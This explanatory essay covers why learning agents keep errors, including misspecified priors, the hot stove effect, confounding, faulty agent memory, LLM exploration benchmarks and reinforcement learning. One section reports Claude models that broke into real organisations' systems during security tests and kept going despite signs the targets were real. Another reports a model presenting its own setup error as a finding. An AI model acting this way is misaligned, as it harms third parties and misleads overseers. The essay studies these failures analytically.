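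An agent that achieves every goal in one environment may still lack causal knowledge. If two things always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause only if someone may interfere with one of them, which is the case Richens and Everitt's theorem covers.

Both theorems assume that the agent is already competent, so neither shows that an agent will become competent. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. The model might be more like a log that no part of the program reads than like a belief. The proof also doesn't depend on where the policy came from. They write that a general agent "must have learned" its model, but if a designer who already knew all the probabilities had written the policy by hand,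 an observer could recover the same model from it.

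## Errors that more experience does not remove

Some errors can persist however much experience an agent gains, because the agent never gets the evidence that would correct them or misreads it. By contrast, an agent that misjudges a coin after ten unlucky tosses will usually correct the mistake after another thousand.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Suppose a learner assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time and thinks both equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8 = ½, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 1.5. After 10 heads and 10 tails, the learner is 98% sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After 50 of each, the odds are over 600 million to one.

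This learner is misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to the beliefs of such learners. These beliefs generally settle on the allowed hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains. For coins, this divergence is D(p, q) from Lai and Robbins's bound, where p is now the true rate and q the hypothesis. D(0.5, 0.6) is 0.020 and D(0.5, 0.2) is 0.223, so the learner settles on 60%. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger hypothesis classes.

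The learner doesn't always settle on the rate closest to the one it observed. After 39 heads in 100 tosses, it would settle on 60% rather than 20%, even though 39% is closer to 20%, because that result would be even more surprising from a 20% coin than from a 60% one.

If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the learner may never settle on one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner that considers only two possible rates of heads, 20% and 80%. With a fair coin, each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that the learner is more than 99.9% sure of one rate or the other. If the tossing continues, the learner will eventually become just as sure of the opposite rate.

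Bayes' rule only compares the allowed hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't reveal that none of them fits. A simple calibration test of the learner's predictions would expose the error, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has less than one chance in a billion of producing 500 heads or fewer in 1,000 tosses.

The usual remedy is to allow more hypotheses. A learner that considers every rate between 0 and 1 will settle very close to 50%. But a larger class can still be misspecified, and its size can make the problem worse. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference* recounts a 2007 result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford about a classification problem with infinitely many hypotheses. So many of them were bad that a Bayesian learner would forever put most of its belief in a bad one, switching from one bad hypothesis to another.

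When a misspecified learner also acts, its choices affect which wrong belief it reaches. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the agent settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth, given how often it takes each action. Suppose a cleaning robot assumes that every room is equally likely to be dirty, but the kitchen is dirty 80% of the time and the bedroom 20%. If nine of its ten daily visits are to the kitchen, it will become sure that rooms are dirty 74% of the time. If a robot with the same assumption makes nine of its ten visits to the bedroom of that house, it will become sure that the figure is 26%.

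### The hot stove effect

Even an agent that considers the truth possible may stop collecting evidence too soon. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and suggested that it may partly explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

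Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and doing nothing pays 0. Each agent keeps trying the option for as long as its average payoff so far is not negative. Half of all agents lose on their first try, give up, and believe forever that the option pays −1. The rest continue, but each one's running total moves up and down at random and eventually falls below zero, so every agent ends up abandoning the option and believing that it loses money. Their estimates average −0.57, while the true average is 0. Averaging the estimates of a million agents instead of ten would not remove this error, because the result would tend to be closer to −0.57.

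These agents lose nothing by giving up, because the option is worth no more than doing nothing. But if it gave +1 on 60% of tries, it would be worth 0.2 per try on average, and two-thirds of the agents would still eventually abandon it.

An agent's overestimates and underestimates of an option don't cancel out, because only overestimates lead to more evidence. An agent that overestimates an option tries it again and corrects its estimate, while one that underestimates it avoids it, so the error remains.

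Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if agents don't avoid an option completely but only try it less when they think it is worse. Suppose that agents try the same option once more after an initial loss and nine more times after an initial win. The early losers' estimates then average −0.5 and the early winners' +0.1, so the overall average is −0.2. Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate such an option. They need not be acting irrationally, since even Rothschild's shop, which experimented optimally, could settle on the worse price.

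An agent can correct the error by occasionally retrying options it has rejected, or by watching someone else try them. Retrying does little harm if the worst result is a bad meal. It is much less attractive if the option may cause serious injury, so the agent may have to accept that it underrates some dangerous options.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a drug helps every kind of patient, and doctors give it mainly to the sickest. The table covers 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones.

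| | Severe cases cured | Mild cases cured | All cases cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 32 of 80 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No drug | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The drug doubles the cure rate in severe cases and improves it in mild ones, but overall it cures 50% of the patients who take it, while 68% of those who don't take it are cured. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the choice of treatment and the result. Records of a million more patients would only confirm these overall rates.

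Those two figures are still correct predictions. Someone who hears that a patient took the drug, and knows nothing else, should expect a cure half the time, because the patient was probably very ill. The mistake is to use the same figures to decide who should take the drug. Causal theory marks the difference with the symbol "do". P(cure | drug) is the cure rate among patients who happened to get the drug, and P(cure | do(drug)) is the rate that would result from giving it to everyone:

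P(cure | do(drug)) = Σ P(cure | severity, drug) × P(severity) = 0.4 × ½ + 0.9 × ½ = 65%

Without the drug, the figure is 0.2 × ½ + 0.8 × ½ = 50%. This calculation, the back-door adjustment, works only if the records include severity and the agent knows it matters. Assigning the drug at random gives the same 65% and 50% without requiring either, and also handles confounders nobody has thought of. An agent that can act therefore has an advantage over one that only reads records, provided it doesn't choose its actions the way the doctors did.

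Agents that experiment can still compare the wrong things. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours, with no assigned task. One agent decided that a ring flew further than other objects because its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable. Another time, an agent that had unexpectedly reached a high ledge removed one supporting block and repeated the manoeuvre, and comparing the two attempts let it estimate how high it could climb.

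### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose an employee believes her boss would fire anyone who asked for a raise. She never asks, so every month she gets the pay she expected. In fact, the boss would have said yes. Nothing that has happened has contradicted her predictions, so another twenty years at the firm won't change her mind.

In game theory, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a situation in which everyone is stuck in this way. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. They may be wrong about what would happen if someone behaved differently, but nobody does, so nobody sees the evidence. The employee can be stuck like this without the unlucky first try that produces the hot stove effect. The dogmatic prior that kept an agent in its corner has the same result, with an environment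 in place of a boss.

She could find out by asking, but she is afraid to ask. It is safer to think about the boss's interests. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies players who use what they know about each other's payoffs to judge how others would respond. If the employee knows that replacing her would cost more than the raise, she has good reason to doubt that her boss would fire her. This helps only as far as she is right about what the boss wants.

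### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent can also mislead itself by treating its own choices as if someone better informed had made them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from recordings of the expert, but they don't show what the expert knew. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and finds a prize every time.

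The rule "whichever box is opened will contain the prize" predicts the expert perfectly, but it fails when the program acts in the expert's place. The program picks a box at random, because the expert opened each box equally often in the recordings, and then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. It therefore predicts that it is certain to find the prize, when its real chance is one half. More recordings of the expert would only strengthen this mistake.

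The location of the prize plays the same role as the severity of the illness, because it determines both the expert's choice and the result. When the program chooses, the location no longer affects the choice, so the choice says nothing about the location:

P(prize on the left | the expert opens left) = 1

P(prize on the left | do(open left)) = ½

The error can build up without any feedback. Suppose the expert is right only 80% of the time, and the prize stays in one box while the program makes several choices without seeing inside. Each time the program chooses the left box, it multiplies its odds that the prize is there by 4. After three such choices, it assigns the left box a probability of 98%.

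*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a program that imitates a successful stock trader without the trader's private information. The program predicts a profit from whatever it buys or sells, because every trade in its data was profitable. Ortega and colleagues suggest that language models can make the same mistake with text. A model that happens to write that cheeseburgers are on the menu may then treat its own sentence as evidence that they are.

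The remedy is for the agent to treat its actions as interventions and learn only from their effects. After action a and observation o, it should update its belief about the hidden state θ by

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

This leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a in that state. Ortega and colleagues point out that the agent also needs to know what causes what. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice of box would be good evidence of the prize's location. They add that the problem may be small when the agent can see nearly everything the expert could.

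### Notes that nobody tests

Most agents built on language models keep the model fixed while they work, and learn by storing records and notes that they consult later. A mistake in this memory can affect every later task that uses it.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's answer tends to resemble the stored answer, right or wrong. If the agent then stores its new answer, an error can spread to later tasks. They tested several rules for what to store, starting from a small memory of examples. One agent answered questions about health records, and another planned the path of a car.

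| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records: success | Driving: success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, even though it gave the agents over 2,000 records instead of 100 or 180. Strict checking did best, but it used an answer key, which deployed agents rarely have. With a language model as the checker, the driving agent did worse than if it had learned nothing. A third agent, which identified attacks on computer networks, showed much smaller differences. These experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

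Repeatedly rewriting lessons from experience can also make stronger models perform worse, even when every record is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop. The model grouped unlike problems together and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied.

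In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents managed their own memories over 400 steps. As the agents gained experience, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and drawing general lessons from them sparingly, though they accept that this can't work forever because the records keep growing.

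Deleting a false lesson may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the lesson has already shaped the agent's actions, so the agent may infer it again from the records of those actions. Their method keeps the records, writes new advice for each task when advice seems useful, and deletes the advice afterwards. Across nine combinations of models and tests, agents using this method succeeded on an average of 59.9% of tasks, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept their lessons and 53.5% for agents that kept only records. An old error can still return through the records, but the agent no longer rereads it as an established rule.

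They also measured the effect of false notes directly. A model solved 23% of 30 tasks without notes, 40% with correct notes and 20% with false ones. The gain from correct notes is fairly convincing, but the loss from false ones is only about one task.

It is hard to tell from an agent's history which notes are harmful. Wang and colleagues compared attempts that used a note with attempts that didn't, but warn that an agent may consult some notes mainly on difficult tasks. Such a note could look harmful because the tasks were difficult, even if it helped. A better test is to remove the note and let the agent try again. Cloos and colleagues did this with an island agent that had wrongly concluded from experience that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When they erased this claim from its memory, the agent built taller towers.

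Agents can run such tests themselves if something prompts them to. Another agent on the island recorded as a fact that a rock could not be placed, but later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to climb. But one of the 13 agents never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms, and never stood on a platform in 30 hours.

A note can also stop an agent from making the test. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent whose requests to an online service time out because the service is briefly overloaded. If it stores "the service failed", it will avoid the service and never find out that it works again, which is the hot stove effect in written form. Their remedy is to store several possible explanations, each with its own probability p. New support of strength s, between 0 and 1, changes this to

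new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − s)

up to a maximum of 0.99, so nothing becomes certain. Support of 0.5 would raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.8. If the evidence favours a rival explanation, p falls to 0.25, however much support it had before. This is much cruder than Bayes' rule, but it did better on average than the other memory systems in their tests. It keeps the alternative in view, though the agent still has to decide to retry the service.

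Other notes were true when written but are now outdated. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that models often miss a change when a later observation implies it without stating it. According to *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), filtering out notes marked as outdated helps when the marks are right, but can do harm when a wrong mark removes something the agent needs.

An agent may keep a false note in its memory even after observing plain evidence against it. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory contained two false claims, that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, even though it continued to observe that the pot was empty.

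### A false premise that survived the evidence

A false statement of this kind had serious results in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents during security tests of Anthropic's Claude models. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access because of a mistake in the set-up, and they broke into other organisations' real systems.

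One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, saw many signs that it was on the real internet and explained nearly all of them away as features of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed the same outputs individually to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the history, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such a sign at only about 1% of its steps.

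Part of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the instructions and a good simulation is supposed to look real. But trust in the instructions should have had a limit. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should then be 91% sure that the internet is real. An agent that counts every realistic detail as proof of a better simulation can never reach that conclusion.

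Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave the company's first account of the events. In September, Anthropic withdrew its early view that the models attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated, saying that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It had since tested the models experimentally by replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In replays from one point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share in which Mythos 5 admitted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet did stop it from continuing by its original route. So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, and Anthropic also blames recklessness.

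The model could have seen that it should stop without knowing whether its target was real, because stopping in a simulation would only have meant failing an exercise, while continuing on the real internet could harm people. In one replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. In all the replays where it admitted some risk and was asked that question, it stopped or scaled back its plans only 7% of the time.

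## How well today's AI agents find things out

An agent built on a language model includes a program around the model, called the harness. The harness adds each new percept to the text the model reads, and the model uses that text to choose its next action. How well the agent explores therefore depends on both the model and how much past information the harness keeps available to the model.

### Early failures with simple bandits

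In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons and 100 turns. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, each of the other four did so 40% of the time, and the model had to find the best one. They tried many different prompts, including some that hinted that the model should explore and some that asked it to reason in writing before choosing.

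In 5 of its 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. Thompson sampling made this mistake in 1% of runs, and a greedy rule, which always presses the button with the best average so far, made it in 48%. As with the hot stove effect, a longer game doesn't help. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 turns, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button in over 60% of runs.

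Two other prompts asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button instead of a single choice. With these prompts, it kept pressing all five buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

GPT-4 explored well only when the prompt included a hint to explore, required written reasoning and gave a summary of each button's record instead of a list of past results. With this prompt, it abandoned the best button once in 40 runs of 200 turns, compared with five times when it got the raw list instead of the summary. The difference could be chance, and the version with the summary earned less in its median run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged the models by how often they abandoned the best button because rewards over so few turns are too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones. For example, the greedy rule earned about as much as Thompson sampling.

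These models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. The concern about summaries is more relevant today, because the record of five buttons is easy to summarise, but in a harder problem it is difficult to know what to keep.

### Working out rules by experiment

Later tests require more than choosing between buttons. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), an agent has to discover a hidden formula by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. It can collect more data, propose a formula or declare that it has finished. Suppose an input of 0 gives 0 and an input of 1 gives 1. The agent has to notice that both x and x² fit, then try an input for which they give different outputs, such as 2, rather than repeat 1.

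*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares people and LLMs on a similar problem of working out causes. For example, if some of four objects can each light a lamp on their own, testing each object alone identifies them in four tries. But if the lamp needs two particular objects together, all four tests leave it dark and any of the six pairs could be the right one, so an agent that tests only single objects can't find the answer.

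In the harder environments, both people and models explored for longer and moved from testing single objects to testing combinations. Stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 adjusted the complexity of their tests to what was still uncertain, which partly matched what people did. This is a large improvement on GPT-4, which tended to settle on one button, but these environments are small enough for an agent to list every hypothesis.

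### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI, announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it uses, so careless exploration lowers it.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports scores from September 2026 under two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

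| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model does far better when it keeps its earlier reasoning. Even with no reasoning effort, it scores 34 points higher in the adapter than its best score in the standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. So even a very strong model has trouble deciding which parts of its experience to write down, much as GPT-4 had trouble with a raw list of button presses.

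Comparisons with older models have to use the same harness. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The curious agents in Crafter had needed far more interactions than people, but they started with untrained networks, whereas Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This probably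 explains much of the difference.

The games are deterministic, which makes them easier than most real problems in one respect. If pressing a key in a given situation moves a block left, it always will, so one try is enough to learn what it does there. Each button in the bandit problem needed dozens of tries. ARC Prize says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not take the result as proof of general intelligence.

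### Does passing a level mean understanding it?

Suppose an agent pushes a red block onto a switch and a door opens. Any block might have worked, or only a red one. The agent has passed the level either way, and it may find out which rule was right only when the next level has a blue block. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), subtitled as a study of a model that "states the rules but skips the test", makes this point about ARC-AGI-3 using a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

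However, more testing does not necessarily lead to more completed levels. Checks use computation, extra descriptions take up room in the model's context window, and exploratory actions lower the score. By value-of-information reasoning, an agent should test the block's colour only if a wrong guess later would waste more than the test does now.

Astra did test its rules when a third harness let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one more to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Sutton wanted from a system that keeps its own knowledge correct. But Astra's performance with these programs is hard to compare with that of the people in ARC Prize's study, who didn't even have a scratch pad.

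In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared their play with 250 attempts by language-model agents. Both groups often tested hypotheses and drew analogies with familiar things. In unfamiliar situations, people tried things without a definite hypothesis more often than the agents did. This could help when the right explanation is one the player hasn't thought of.

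Epoch AI, a research group, had models play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, repeatedly. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience from one game to the next. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Finding the card was a real discovery, but a perfect score that depends on it is weak evidence of how well the model had learned the rest of the game.

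### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments when computing time is scarce. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The tested model describes an experiment, a second model writes the code and runs it on a single graphics processor, and the tested model reads the report and decides what to try next. The second model is the same in every run, so the benchmark measures how well the tested model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them, largely independent of its programming skill.

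Each run allows 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the model is compared with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, so it would need roughly 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The figure is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

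This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have therefore mainly become quicker at reaching good results. They have also become more persistent. 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their result in the last ten hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

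The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much results varied when the same experiment was repeated, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Repetition matters more as an agent tries more changes. If an agent tests 20 changes that have no effect, measuring each once, the best will on average appear to beat the baseline by almost two standard deviations of the noise. If the agent records every such result as an improvement, it will accumulate false lessons in its notes.

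An agent learns little from an experiment whose result is easy to predict, so Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested prediction on over 2,600 records of past experiments. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new experiments in the same setting. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer, which suggests that what an agent learns while working can matter more than its built-in knowledge.

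Agents can also get stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) ran the same agent several times on the same research task and found that the runs often levelled off at very different scores. Much more computing time didn't close the gaps, because each run kept producing variations on similar solutions. The paper's method periodically splits the agent into several copies. Each copy keeps the files but starts a new conversation, and after a while only the copy with the highest score continues. Over 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single long run and by 44% over picking the best of several separate runs, with the same computing budget. An agent's conversation may help keep it on an early idea, though repeatedly selecting the best copy must also account for some of the improvement.

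### When there is no score to follow

AI agents did much worse in Epoch AI's tests of ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Every model fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task, even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so asking them to review their own work might not have helped.

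In an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and one of the tasks shows the kind of mistake an agent with that grade can make. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra's data were accurate, but it presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, when its own setting had caused them.

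This is compatible with TasteVal's results because the tasks differ. In TasteVal, the researcher receives a fixed problem and gets a reliable score for each attempt, usually within minutes, so after a low score the obvious response is to try again. In Epoch's tasks, which include planning research projects and designing graphics, the model has to judge for itself what is worth finding out and whether its work is good enough. The grades also mean different things, so a model can raise a score more efficiently than an expert and still hand in a report that an employer would send back. Hong and colleagues point out that work that meets 65% of the requirements is still a failed task.

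Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation. In four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and the validation scores from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts had worked with the scores. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden scores poorly.

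Other tests of open-ended research had results similar to Epoch's. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion but calls it tentative, with larger samples and newer models still to come.

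These comparisons also somewhat favor humans, because the target is always research that succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a new technique fail. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn looked for submissions with a component that did not exist anywhere in the literature. They found none among 540 by models and none by the human experts. Given 40 hours on one processor, most people also combine existing methods.

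Today's AI agents seem to be weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his papers had used, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 fit this pattern, since people had already chosen the questions and could use a proof checker to test whether an answer was right.

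### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model that keeps returning to its first idea may be able to produce better ones but rarely does. Developers try to bring these out with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already had more often.

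In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after such training by counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model, or base model, solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost always solve both at least once, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

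Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and could even narrow the range of those solutions. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did add something new, as one would expect, since the stronger model supplies outside information.

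One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of those problems. But in another 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed.

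Researchers at Nvidia replied with a longer experiment in *ProRL*, also from 2025, training a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many times it tried, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weak. This is fairly good evidence against any general rule that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities. AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, had already made such a rule implausible. Yue and colleagues' result is better read as a finding about exploration, because training can strengthen only the solutions that a model tries.

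The distinction between adding and sharpening also blurs in long tasks. In the chain of 20 choices, a model that gets each step right half the time almost never completes the task. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Training has only sharpened the model's ability at each step, but anyone watching the whole task would say the model had learned to do something it couldn't do before.

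### Withholding knowledge from a model

Designers can also try to limit a model by keeping knowledge out of it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

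The filtered models contained far less knowledge of the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it, over ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training. Training a finished model to refuse certain requests usually leaves the knowledge in the network, and anyone who can modify the model may be able to recover it with a little more training.

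But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read and apply new ones. In terms of the earlier inequality, filtering reduced the information about the world that built-in knowledge provided, but not what the agent's history could add. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

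The models were small, and answering questions with the relevant text at hand is much easier than doing a long task. A larger model might also infer some of what the filter removed, but only what the remaining text implied.
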